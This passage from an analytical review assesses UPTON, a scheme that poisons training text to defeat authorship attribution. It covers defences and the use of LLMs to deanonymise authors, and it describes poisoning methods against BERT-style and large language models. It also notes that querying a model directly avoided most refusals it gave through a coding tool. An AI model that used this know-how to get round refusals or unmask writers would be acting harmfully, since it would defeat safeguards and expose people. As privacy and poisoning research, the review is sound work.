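The WJO experiment also requires more articles than the corpus contains. With 310 clean articles, a 75% poison rate means 930 poisoned ones, or 1,240 in all, but the training set has 600 articles and the entire corpus has 772. Even a 50% rate would need 620 training articles, so only the 25% rate fits the design as described.

Wang and colleagues could still have reached the stated rates by using fewer clean articles than they report, repeating some of the poisoned ones, or altering articles that were also in the clean part. In the 2022 preprint they acknowledge that the clean and poisoned articles in their WJO test overlap, and the 2023 version may have the same problem. An overlap changes what the experiment measures. The warm start is meant to represent a situation where the attributor has old columns in their original form and new columns only in altered form,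 but with an overlap the attributor has both versions of the same column.

The other datasets cause less difficulty. IMDb10 needs 4,000 reviews at the highest rate, and IMDb62 needs exactly the 20,000 used in the cold start. Enron needs 40,000 e-mails, which is 10,000 more than in the cold start.

### The order of training

An attributor with old clean posts and new altered ones can train on them in two ways. *Joint training* pools them and minimises

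Σ_clean ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) + Σ_poisoned ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ).

*Continued training* starts from the θ that fits the clean posts and then minimises only the second sum. That sum does not penalise errors on the clean posts, so the classifier may lose what it learned from them.

Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Effective Authorship Attribution* how severe this loss can be when every text is clean. They fine-tuned BERT on 31 of the 62 IMDb reviewers and reached 98.37% accuracy. They then added the other 31 reviewers in five rounds, training each time only on the new reviewers' texts. After the last round, accuracy over all 62 was 11.27%. That round introduced seven reviewers, who make up 11.29% of the total, so the classifier was probably attributing every text to one of those seven.

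Keeping a few old texts prevented most of the forgetting. When Rahgouy and colleagues saved 20 of each earlier author's 600 training reviews and mixed them into every round, the final accuracy was 88.23%. With two saved reviews per author, it was 56.95%.

Forgetting should be milder in *UPTON*, because the new posts are by authors the classifier was already trained on, so training on them doesn't teach it to stop predicting those authors. But the altered posts can still replace what it has learned about how those authors write.

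The 2022 preprint used continued training on poisoned texts alone. It also gave the amount of poisoned text as 50%, 100% or 200% of the clean text, which correspond to poison rates of 33%, 50% and 67% by the 2023 measure. Its "50%" setting therefore has half as much poison per clean text as the 2023 version's "50%" setting.

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they used joint or continued training for the 2023 version. Their poison rate is a share of the clean and poisoned texts combined, which suggests joint training. But in the batch test they describe retraining the clean RoBERTa model as the poisoned texts arrive, which sounds more like continued training. They report no comparison of the two.

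The class-wide results fit continued training better than joint training. At a 25% poison rate on IMDb10, the attributor has about 100 clean reviews by each author and 33 altered ones. Suppose the alterations were perfect and Anna's 33 looked exactly like Ben's writing. In joint training, which pools the clean and altered reviews, Ben's style would still appear 100 times under his name and 33 times under hers, so his name would remain the better guess. Hers would become the better guess only above a 50% poison rate. Joint training should therefore do little harm at 25%, yet the reported accuracy at that rate is 58.01%. An early fall in accuracy makes sense if the classifier finished its training on the altered reviews alone, because the clean ones would no longer offset them.

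The sample-wide results are harder to reconcile with continued training. After training on 3,000 altered reviews and no clean ones, RoBERTa should have fallen towards the 68% that sample-wide poisoning produced in the cold start, but it stayed at 97.72%. A short second stage of training might explain this, but it would also have limited the damage from class-wide poisoning.

Training one classifier both ways on the same texts would resolve the question with little extra work, since most of the work is in producing the altered texts. The answer matters a great deal for privacy because an attributor who already has the clean posts can easily pool them with the new ones. If pooling restores most of the accuracy, the warm-start figures apply only to attributors who update their classifiers carelessly.

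### Releasing posts in batches

A news site publishes continuously, so its altered posts reach the attributor a few at a time. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues' 2023 version starts with the clean RoBERTa model, poisons texts in batches with the BERT surrogate, and retrains RoBERTa as the batches arrive. They give one batch size per dataset, which apparently applies to both the poisoning and the retraining: 50 texts for WJO, 1,000 for IMDb10, 2,000 for IMDb62 and 60 for Enron.

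The Enron figure of 60 e-mails must be wrong, and may be a misprint for 6,000. Each size was chosen so that one batch could train a clean model to about 50% accuracy, but 60 e-mails can cover at most 60 of the 100 employees, with one example each.

Accuracy falls rapidly under class-wide poisoning as more batches arrive, but stays nearly flat under the other two strategies. On IMDb62, class-wide poisoning reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 36.34% after 10,000 altered reviews, while the other two left it at around 95%.

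That 36.34% is lower than the 39.45% in the warm-start table, although the table's figure comes from 15,000 altered reviews. Both tests appear to start from the same clean model. Sampling error on a test set of several thousand reviews is too small to explain the three-point gap, but variation between training runs could. The gap would also be consistent with continued training, because repeated updates on altered reviews can erode what the classifier learned from clean ones.

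The curves show the number of texts but not how long writers take to produce them. On IMDb62, 10,000 reviews is about 161 per author. A columnist who published once a week would need three years to write that many, and her earlier columns would remain available in their original form. If an update made the classifier worse, the attributor could also keep using the old one.

### Poisoning selected authors

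A platform might offer poisoning only to writers who ask for it, instead of altering some of every writer's posts. The poison rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of partial poisoning. If all writers post equally often, the rate is 10% whether the platform alters a tenth of each writer's posts or every post by a tenth of the writers. The attributor still has plenty of Anna's real writing in the first case but may have none in the second.

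In the 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues tested poisoning half the authors and poisoning a tenth of them. When a tenth were poisoned, the classifier's accuracy on those authors' texts fell to 8.54% on Enron and 16.37% on IMDb10, while the other authors' texts remained as easy to attribute as before. The 2023 version does not include this test, so there are no results for an attributor who uses RoBERTa or DistilBERT.

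These are some of the strongest results in either version. The accuracies are well below the 29% to 39% that class-wide poisoning of every author achieved in 2023, and 16.37% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. But a tenth of IMDb10's authors is only one person, and if her style happened to be easy to disguise, another reviewer might have got much less protection. The Enron result is better evidence because it covers ten poisoned authors.

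When only one author in IMDb10 was poisoned, nobody imitated her, yet the classifier failed to recognise about five in six of her texts. This also counts against the explanation that accuracy stays near 35% in the cold start because the classifier still recognises the authors whom nobody imitates.

Traces of the editing might account for the difference. TextFooler sometimes chooses words that hardly any writer would, such as "merging" for "meeting" in the published sample. If Anna is the only poisoned author, these traces appear only in her training posts, so the classifier can learn to recognise her by them instead of by her real habits. Her anonymous texts contain no such traces, so the classifier attributes those texts to other people. When the platform poisons everyone's posts, the traces appear under every name and no longer identify anyone.

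If this is right, the platform might not need a surrogate to protect a few volunteers. Replacing some of Anna's words with unusual synonyms chosen at random could have much the same effect. An easy test would be to poison each of the ten IMDb10 reviewers one at a time, once using a surrogate and once using random unusual synonyms. This would also show how much the protection depends on the writer.

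Selective poisoning can harm the writers who are left out. The classifier has to attribute Anna's unrecognised texts to somebody else. Suppose it attributes them all to Ben, recognises 98% of Ben's own texts, and the two write equally often. About 46% of the texts it attributes to Ben would then be Anna's. The classifier's accuracy on Ben's own texts would not change, but an employer looking for a whistle-blower would have a new and misleading reason to suspect him.

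### Random damage

Stylometry, the statistical study of style, can tolerate a large amount of random damage. Eder, in *Mind your corpus*, a conference paper from 2012, damaged collections of English, German and Polish novels and Latin prose in 100 steps of increasing severity. After each step he attributed the texts with Burrows's Delta, a method that compares word frequencies. Delta expresses the frequency of each common word as a standard score z, the number of standard deviations from the average for the collection, and then calculates the distance between texts A and B as

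Δ(A, B) = (1/m) Σ | zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B) |,

where m is the number of words on the list. An unsigned text goes to the author with the smallest distance. Eder repeated each test with 30 lists, from the 100 most frequent words to the 3,000 most frequent.

In the first experiment he replaced random letters with other letters, as a bad scan might. With lists of up to 500 words, accuracy held up well, and in some cases damage to 20% of the letters made no difference. Longer lists failed at much lower levels of damage. The most frequent words tend to be short and so are more likely to escape damage. At 20% damage, a three-letter word has a 51% chance of surviving and a nine-letter word only 13%.

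When Eder added noise directly to the word frequencies, the pattern reversed. Accuracy fell with short word lists but hardly changed with the longest ones, even when the noise was as large as the natural variation in the words' frequencies. No single list length therefore resists every kind of damage.

In the third experiment, the closest to poisoning, Eder replaced a growing share of the words in each text with words drawn at random from the whole collection. Accuracy declined gently in the three modern languages, and in Latin it was still quite good with 40% of the words replaced. By comparison, the class-wide edit in the published film review changed less than 2% of the words.

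A short calculation explains why random replacement does so little. If a word has frequency f in Anna's writing and an average frequency of f̄ in the collection, then replacing a share p of her words changes f to about

(1 − p)f + p f̄.

The same happens to Ben's frequency, so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − p but keeps its direction. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and Delta divides by it, so the shrinkage cancels and only some extra random variation remains. Class-wide poisoning adds Ben's favourite words to Anna's posts in particular, which can reverse the direction of the difference.

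The comparison is limited because Eder used long texts and an older method, and he damaged the whole collection evenly. His unsigned texts had the same kind of errors as his signed ones, whereas *UPTON* alters only the training texts, so they differ from the texts the classifier has to attribute. Eder also deliberately excluded collections in which only some samples are damaged, which is the state of an archive that a platform has only begun to poison.

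## Can the person training the classifier detect or undo the poisoning?

Wang and colleagues tested only one countermeasure, a spelling corrector. They ran the training texts through NeuSpell, a neural spelling-correction toolkit, and trained the attributor's classifier on the output. In the 2023 version of *UPTON*, accuracy after class-wide poisoning and correction was 24.70% on IMDb10 and 40.60% on WJO, so much of the damage remained.

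The corrector was unlikely to remove the poison, because a spelling corrector looks for words that the writer probably mistyped, and "startling" and "reply" are correctly spelled words that fit their sentence. In the 2022 preprint's test on IMDb10, NeuSpell made 0.132 corrections per text in the original reviews and 0.131 in the class-wide poisoned ones, or about one for every eight reviews. Nearly every poisoned review contains at least one edit, so even if every correction had undone an edit, the corrector would have removed about an eighth of them at most. Spelling correction is a better test of backdoors, because a meaningless trigger such as "qvx" looks like a typing error.

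It is harder to tell whether the correction restored any accuracy. Compared with the 2023 version's main results for IMDb10, correcting the spelling would have lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points, which makes little sense. But the 24.70% already appears in the 2022 preprint, where the classifier was BERT and its accuracy without correction was 27.24%. The like-for-like change is therefore a fall of 2.5 points. For WJO, the answer depends on which classifier produced the 40.60%:

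| Possible baseline for WJO | Accuracy without correction | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2022 preprint) | 19.34% | +21.26 points |
| RoBERTa (2023) | 29.39% | +11.21 points |
| DistilBERT (2023) | 35.61% | +4.99 points |

A 5-point rise could be due to chance on such a small test set, but a 21-point rise would mean NeuSpell had recovered more than a third of the lost accuracy.

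### Clean texts as a check on updates

The simplest precaution for an attributor who has some texts known to be unaltered is to test each retrained classifier on them and go back to the old one if accuracy has fallen. Nobody seems to have tried this on poisoned authorship data, but the preprint's figures suggest that it would work. In one of its tests, a classifier for the 62 film reviewers fell from roughly 90% accuracy to 49.83% after retraining on 3,000 class-wide poisoned reviews. On 62 clean reviews, one by each reviewer, it would get about 55 right before the update and 31 after it, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

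In the preprint, the attributor follows a similar rule, saving an update only if it improves accuracy on a test set. This works only if every test text is clean, but the test set may include some of the newly collected posts. A classifier trained on altered posts will probably do well on other altered posts, so poisoned updates could pass the test.

Wang and colleagues also dismiss methods for detecting adversarial examples, because these usually need information about clean data or a clean model. In a warm start, the attributor has both and can use the old classifier to screen the new posts. If it attributes Anna's old posts to Anna but most of her new ones to Ben, the attributor has found both the altered posts and Anna's target author. This is only reasoning, and the screen might miss edits that fool the BERT surrogate but not the attributor's model.

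The old classifier cannot recognise writers who joined the platform after it was trained, so an attributor who goes back to it needs clean text from another source to identify them.

### Recovering the originals

Web archives, e-mail newsletters, syndicated copies and other people's quotations may preserve the original wording after a platform has altered its own archive. The texts in the four *UPTON* datasets, for example, were already public in their original form, so anyone who wanted to identify their writers could ignore the poisoned versions.

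New posts are safer if the platform alters them before anyone outside sees them. But a columnist may also put the unaltered article on her own website. An attributor who finds both versions can see which words the platform changed and look for the same replacements in her other posts. Nobody has measured how much of a real platform's archive an attributor could recover in these ways.

In experiments on photographs, a minority of clean data can help a lot. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of poison. Accuracy on clean images was between 14% and 22% when all the training images were altered, and between 84% and 92% when a fifth of them were clean. But a fifth of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images, enough to learn a good deal from alone. The warm-start results for class-wide poisoning were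 much worse for the attributor, possibly because of the order of training.

### Reversing the author swap

A handful of clean texts per author may be too few to train a classifier but enough to correct a poisoned one. Take the closed cycle described earlier, in which Anna's posts imitate Ben, Ben's imitate Carla, Carla's imitate Dan and Dan's imitate Anna. Suppose the attributor runs ten clean texts by each of them through the poisoned classifier, with these invented results:

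| True author | Answer "Anna" | Answer "Ben" | Answer "Carla" | Answer "Dan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The classifier is right about 12 of the 40 texts, or 30%. But when it answers "Dan", the text is by Anna six times out of nine. The attributor can replace each answer with the author who most often lies behind it, so "Dan" becomes Anna, "Anna" becomes Ben, "Ben" becomes Carla and "Carla" becomes Dan. That gives 24 right answers, or 60%, without any retraining. If C_ij is the number of clean texts by author i that the classifier attributes to j, the corrected answer is

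argmaxᵢ C_ij.

The same 40 texts determined the corrections, so the attributor would need others to check the 60%.

Class-wide poisoning is effective because its errors are consistent, and that consistency also makes it reversible. Sample-wide poisoning probably causes scattered errors, which leave no consistent pattern, but it also does less damage. Uneven targets only partly prevent reversal. In the earlier example where two writers imitated Anna and nobody imitated Dan, the answer "Dan" could mean either Carla or Dan, but each of the other three answers still pointed to one person.

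This too is untested on authorship. Wang and colleagues do not report how the errors are distributed. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the errors did follow the assigned swap. A poisoner could make the pattern harder to learn by changing the targets from month to month, but older posts under the same name would then train the classifier toward different targets than newer ones, which would probably weaken the poison.

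### Removing the choice of synonyms

An attributor with no clean texts could try to remove the edits from the altered ones. Paraphrasing every post before training would overwrite many of TextFooler's substitutions, but also the writer's own choices. Heavy rewriting is itself a way of hiding an author, so this defense could harm the classifier as much as the poisoning does.

A narrower method would treat synonyms as one word. TextFooler takes its replacement candidates from published word vectors, so the attributor can use the same vectors to put "shocking", "startling" and "appalling" in one group, and "answer" and "reply" in another. If the attributor then replaces each grouped word with its group's label in both the training posts and the unsigned texts, the original and altered versions of Anna's sentence about the senator become identical. The classifier can no longer use her habitual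 choice among synonyms, but it can still use her function words, punctuation and subjects.

The grouping is harder than this example suggests. "Answer" is close to "reply", "reply" to "response" and "response" to "reaction", so a group can grow until it contains words with quite different meanings. But small groups would miss replacements based on the wrong sense of a word, such as "merging" for "meeting". No published test shows whether a group size in between would work for authorship attribution.

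JPEG compression is a tested equivalent of paraphrasing for photographs. It discards fine detail, including some of the added noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, applied it to CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a method called GUE. Light compression raised a pretrained network's accuracy from 23.17% to 60.94%. Paraphrasing may be less useful than this result suggests, because it can remove much of what identifies a columnist, whereas a cat is still easy to recognize in a compressed photograph.

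### Training a classifier to resist small changes

Adversarial training leaves the altered posts as they are and changes the training. For each post, the attributor searches for the small further change δ′ that most misleads the classifier, and then trains on the result with the author's name unchanged:

min_θ Σ max_δ′ ℓ( f_θ(x + δ + δ′), y ).

Here x + δ is the post as the platform released it. Suppose the permitted changes include the one that reverses the platform's edits, δ′ = −δ. Then the original post x is among the versions searched, and

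max_δ′ ℓ( f_θ(x + δ + δ′), y ) ≥ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ).

If permitted changes can turn the poisoned text back into the original, a classifier with a low loss on the worst version must also have a low loss on the original, which the attributor has never seen. For text, the permitted changes would be synonym swaps. These are reversible, since "shocking" can be swapped for "startling" and back again, so many originals should be reachable.

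The argument does not guarantee that training can find such a classifier. If the worst swaps can make Anna's posts look like almost anyone's, the loss will stay high. The search also takes a lot of computation. TextFooler needs thousands of queries for one news article, and adversarial training would repeat the search many times as the classifier changed.

Tests on authorship have dealt with altered unsigned texts rather than altered training texts. In *Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) trained attribution classifiers on obfuscated writing, which cut the effectiveness of existing obfuscation methods from 20–30% to 5–10%. These classifiers did worse when the attributor guessed wrongly about whether or how a writer had disguised a text, but they still did at least as well as classifiers without this training.

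Their attributor trains on altered texts to recognise altered texts, whereas an attributor facing *UPTON* has to recognise unaltered ones after the same kind of training. Someone could adapt the method by running TextFooler on clean posts and training on both versions, so that the classifier learns which features survive the edits. This requires clean posts, although they might come from other writers.

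Adding artificial texts to the training data does not always help. In *Forging the Forger*, Corbara and Moreo (2024) trained verification models with generated imitations of an author's style, labelled as someone else's work. They tried three kinds of text generator on five datasets. The imitations helped in many of the adversarial settings, but too sporadically for the method to be practical.

### What worked on poisoned photographs

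Dang and colleagues tested adversarial training and their own method, progressive staged training, on the poison of Fowl and colleagues, from which *UPTON* takes its approach. They based their method on a pattern they noticed in ordinary training on poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images rises for the first few passes through the data, because the network is learning real features along with the noise. Around the third pass, the network begins to rely on the noise, and accuracy on clean images collapses.

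Staged training checks whether the network has fallen back on the noise by measuring how it clusters the training images, since a network that has done so sorts them into unusually tight and well-separated clusters. When the measure crosses a threshold, the program returns to the network saved after the previous pass and slows down learning, starting with the layers nearest the input. Dang and colleagues start with those layers because a network did better on poisoned images when its early layers came from a clean network than when its late layers did. The full version also varies the colours of the images and ends with fine-tuning.

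These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on images poisoned by Fowl and colleagues' method:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Full staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.82% | 73.84% | 85.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.17% | 71.26% | 83.31% |
| VGG-16 | 13.08% | 58.68% | 51.38% |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.43% | 38.88% | 46.63% |
| WideResNet-28 | 13.91% | 74.81% | 60.15% |
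| WideResNet-34 | 9.78% | 76.95% | 84.72% |

The six networks reach 92% to 95% accuracy when trained on clean images. Both methods recover much of the accuracy lost to poisoning, but the amount varies by network, and DenseNet-121 stays below 50%. How well adversarial training works also depends on the type of poison. Against another type, called HYPO, it raised the six networks' average accuracy only from 13.64% to 14.50%.

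Staged training is a particular concern for a platform that poisons everything, because the method needs no clean data. Its clustering measure uses the altered training images. Dang and colleagues' results for photographs are hard to reconcile with the survey by Li and colleagues, which describes the disruption from unlearnable data, in contrast to backdoors, as often irrevocable.

It is not known whether staged training would work on text. BERT, too, might learn real habits of style before false ones, in which case an attributor with a few clean texts could stop training when accuracy on those texts peaked. But nobody has published the learning curve of a poisoned authorship attribution classifier, and a few changed words could take effect at a different stage of training than noise spread over a whole image.

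Pretraining weakens many image poisons as well. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with Huang and colleagues' noise. The network reached 16.42% accuracy from random starting weights, but 61.82% when pretrained on ImageNet. Making the noise with a pretrained surrogate lowered the pretrained network's accuracy only slightly, to 59.84%. In *UPTON*, however, class-wide poisoning lowered the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT even though all three are pretrained.

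The difference may lie in the type of poison. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examines pretrained image networks whose early layers stay fixed during fine-tuning. It finds that those layers respond mainly to the broad patterns of natural images and filter out finer noise. TextFooler inserts ordinary English words, which a pretrained language model should process normally. An attributor could still test whether freezing BERT's early layers helps, but there is less reason to expect that it would.

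### Poison that has to outlast later classifiers

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person alters a photograph once, before posting it. Anyone who copies it can keep it for years and try every new method on it, while the person can no longer change the copy. They examined Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter photographs to defeat facial recognition. A company could simply wait for better recognition models, which nullified the protection of old pictures. A company with access to the programs could also detect altered pictures and train a model to resist the alterations.

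The argument applies to signed posts almost unchanged. TextFooler is public, so an attributor can take as long as they need to study the patterns in its edits. If there were an independent 10% chance each year that someone found a way to defeat the poison, a post would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of still being protected after ten years. The anonymous text will usually remain available too, so a later success can expose a writer who was safe when she published.

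A platform can improve its poison, but only for posts it has yet to release. Li, Xu and colleagues designed a poison called BAIT for pretrained networks. It searches for noise tied so strongly to one class that adding it to a picture of something else makes the network predict that class. BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, where chance is 10%. Targeting only the most easily confused wrong classes reduced it to 23.68%, and adding random and then very dissimilar classes lowered it the rest of the way. This raises doubt about *UPTON*'s preference for nearby authors, although TextFooler often fails to reach distant ones. Very heavy JPEG compression still restored accuracy under BAIT to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for equally compressed clean images.

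In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) alter pictures and their accompanying text together to spoil them as training data for models that process both. They design the changes against several surrogate models at once and report that the protection withstands purification, adversarial training and mixing with other data. A platform could likewise poison its posts against both BERT and an n-gram classifier. However, these results come from the method's own developers, and earlier poisons also looked strong before other researchers tried to break them.

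The poisoner's best reply to the argument about later models is that word substitution can destroy evidence. An altered photograph must still show a recognisable face, so a better model may still recognise it. But once a platform has replaced "shocking" and kept no public copy of the original, the post no longer shows which synonym Anna chose, and no later classifier is guaranteed to recover it. This favours heavy editing, because light editing leaves most of the evidence in place. Class-wide poisoning changed one word in the published 60-word review, so a classifier that learned to ignore that word could still use the other 59.

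Some writers also need protection only for a limited time. If a whistle-blower's employer can no longer retaliate once an inquiry ends, poisoning that misleads classifiers for the next two years may be enough. An activist whose government keeps files for decades cannot rely on such short-term protection.

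## Does poisoning protect authors from large language models?

Someone who wants to identify an anonymous writer may no longer need to train a classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave large language models one unsigned text at a time and asked who wrote it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, identified the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. *UPTON* works by spoiling the posts that an attributor trains on, but here the only training was done earlier by the model's developer, using text from many sources.

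### Naming an author from one text

The model is prompted for a name (or a username, for Reddit comments), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the features of the text that point to that person. It gets no list of candidates, no writing samples from any candidate and no web access.

Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts. Some were private reviews whose authorship had never been public, and the rest appeared online after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. The largest set contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. One member of the team had been the conference's programme co-chair and ran all the tests on these reviews. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48.8%), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (37.7%), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (22.3%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.4%),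 the only model with public weights. A random guess from the full list of reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list.

Fable 5.2 identified the right account for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5 and 10% for Argon. The 69% figure in the abstract covers only people who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the same forum in the previous year.

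The confidence scores make the results more useful to an attributor than these averages suggest. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An employer could ignore the other answers.

### Exposure during pretraining

Desai and colleagues conclude that a model can identify people whose writing appeared often enough in its pretraining data. On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 2% for people with no recent activity in the forum, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and 69% for those with more than 500. It correctly attributed 4% of stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

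The models' developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how much of a person's writing a model has seen. The team instead gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts it would identify.

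This is good evidence that the models recognise people who appear in their training data, but weaker evidence that training on those people's prose is the cause. A prolific researcher is also easier to guess from the subject of a review. The closest measure to a direct count of exposure was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. That count had a correlation of only 0.31 with Fable 5.2's accuracy on that reviewer. Nobody has trained the same model with and without a person's writing and compared the results.

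Synonym changes leave the subject of a text intact, so they may offer little protection if a model identifies authors by subject rather than style. Desai and colleagues tested how much Opus 5.5 relies on subject, using 34 recent papers about language technology. Given five keywords on a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on it, the model named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it had the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right for 76%. Subject knowledge therefore explains much of the accuracy, though probably not all of it.

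One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 correctly identified him, citing that description, his specialist view of the link between income and happiness, and his British spelling. TextFooler might have changed "primarily", but it would have left most of these clues in his signed writing.

### Rewriting and refusals

To test rewriting as a defence, the study had Argon rewrite the unsigned texts to make their style less identifiable while keeping their meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. Both models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% on the private reviews volunteered by six researchers. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit, and only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. Rewriting gave well-known authors little protection. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar,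 it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

The models could also refuse to answer. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the team used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they queried the model directly. An attributor can therefore query the model directly to get more answers.

Rewriting the unsigned text is evasion. Desai and colleagues did not alter any training text, so their results do not directly measure how well poisoning would work.

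### Where *UPTON*'s assumptions fail

A language model can name anyone mentioned in its training data, whereas the attributor in *UPTON* is limited to a fixed list of authors and one platform's posts. The model's developer may have collected Anna's writing from her blog, her old employer and an archive as well as from the platform.

If a model has already learned from Anna's clean columns, altering them today does not change that model. Anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can keep it indefinitely. Removing what a trained model has learned is a different problem, called machine unlearning. The survey by Li and colleagues describes unlearning as corrective and unlearnable data as preventive. Only someone with access to the weights, such as the developer, can perform unlearning.

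The effect on future models is less clear. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If a column begins with Anna's name, the model can learn which words tend to follow that name. When it later reads an unsigned text x, it can in effect reverse the association:

p(Anna | x) ∝ p(x | Anna) · p(Anna).

Class-wide poisoning would try to make p(x | Anna) wrong. Suppose Anna uses some word with frequency f_A and Ben with frequency f_B, and the platform makes each imitate the other perfectly. If altered posts make up a share q of all the text under each name, the model learns the frequencies

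Anna: (1 − q) f_A + q f_B

Ben: (1 − q) f_B + q f_A,

and the difference between them is

(1 − 2q)(f_A − f_B).

The difference reverses only if more than half of the text under both names is altered. If 40 of Anna's 100 columns and 40 of Ben's 100 are altered, q is 0.4 and the difference shrinks to a fifth of its original size, but it still points to the right person. With many such words, that may be enough to identify the author. This calculation simplifies real training, in which altered posts might count for more if a developer trained on the newest text last.

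Under the same formula, poisoning could protect some authors. A writer who starts publishing tomorrow, only on a platform that alters all her text before release, would have a q of 1. If the alterations worked, a future model would learn her style incorrectly. But it might still identify her by her subjects, and edits that mislead a BERT surrogate might not mislead a much larger model.

A platform could instead use a large language model as its surrogate. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, given only the username and forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the intended account for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and could identify from real comments, but for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor could identify. Such a surrogate could steer posts towards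 well-known writers but apparently not towards obscure ones. Its rewriting would also change the posts far more than replacing a few words with synonyms does.

### Label hints

Three methods of making text unlearnable come closer to this setting than *UPTON* does, but none of their developers tested them on authorship. The oldest, from *Make Text Unlearnable*, replaces that paper's computationally intensive word search with a simple pattern that puts the same symbol in every text with the same label. For example, it can end positive film reviews with "!" and negative ones with "@".

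The pattern makes the label so easy to predict that the classifier stops learning from everything else, as with Huang and colleagues' noise on photographs. When BERT trained on film reviews marked this way, the gradients that drive learning had almost disappeared after about 250 training steps. The pattern also worked on news topics and, when modified to mark the position of the answer, on questions about a passage.

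Poisoning can protect a single class. When only the "World" articles in a news collection carried the symbol, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of unmarked test articles on world news and 93% of those on other topics. This resembles the *UPTON* preprint's result for a tenth of the authors, but the method does not steer text toward a chosen author. If Anna's posts carried the mark, the classifier would learn to identify her by it and could then attribute her unmarked anonymous text to anyone.

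A mark of this kind should do little in pretraining. A classifier has to predict only the label, so a mark that hints at the label can reduce its loss to zero. A language model has to predict every word of Anna's column, and a symbol at the end can't help it predict the words before it, so it would still learn how she writes. An attributor or developer could also delete the symbols before training.

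### RegText

RegText, from *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, hides its hints among ordinary words. It scores each word w for each label y by

log₂( p(w, y)³ / (p(w) p(y)) ) − 2 log₂(1 + F_w),

where F_w is the number of times the word occurs in the dataset. The first term is high for words that tend to occur with one label, and the second penalises common words. In film reviews, "good" is informative but common, while the name of a director such as Nolan may be informative and rare. RegText then inserts top-scoring words at random places in the training texts. The stated rate of 1% of the words would round down to no insertions in a typical 43-word news item. The reported similarity between the original and altered texts fits a rate of about 10% better.

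OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified 91.6% of film reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, 97.8% after fine-tuning on clean reviews and 87.5% after fine-tuning on altered ones. The accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, improved from 72.9% to 82.0% after fine-tuning on altered reviews, compared with 96.7% after fine-tuning on clean ones.

The paper also includes a control that *UPTON* lacks, which inserts random words at the same places. On a mixture of sentiment tasks, clean fine-tuning raised the base Llama model's score by 31.3 points, compared with 20.3 with random insertions and 12.5 with RegText. Random insertions therefore accounted for more than half of RegText's reduction in the gain from fine-tuning.

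Class-wide poisoning adds words to Anna's posts that suggest Ben, whereas RegText would add rare words that already suggest Anna. A classifier might rely on these rare words and fail to recognize her anonymous texts, which seldom contain them. But if she did use one in an anonymous text, the poisoning would have made that word stronger evidence that she was the author.

### TextCloak

*TextCloak* (July 2026) aims at language models that someone fine-tunes to answer questions, solve mathematical problems or write code. These tasks have open-ended answers, so there is often no small set of labels to attach a hint to. Its generator, a version of Llama-3-8B, rewrites a batch of training questions in four different ways and leaves the answers unchanged. For each version, the program

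1. fine-tunes a copy of a surrogate model on the rewritten batch for one step,
2. measures the copy's loss on clean examples it has not seen, and
3. rewards the generator for a high loss, with a penalty if the rewriting strays too far from the original meaning or reads unnaturally.

With L for the loss on clean examples, and S_sem and S_nat for the scores for meaning and naturalness, the reward is

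L + min(S_sem − 0.9, 0) + min(S_nat − 0.9, 0).

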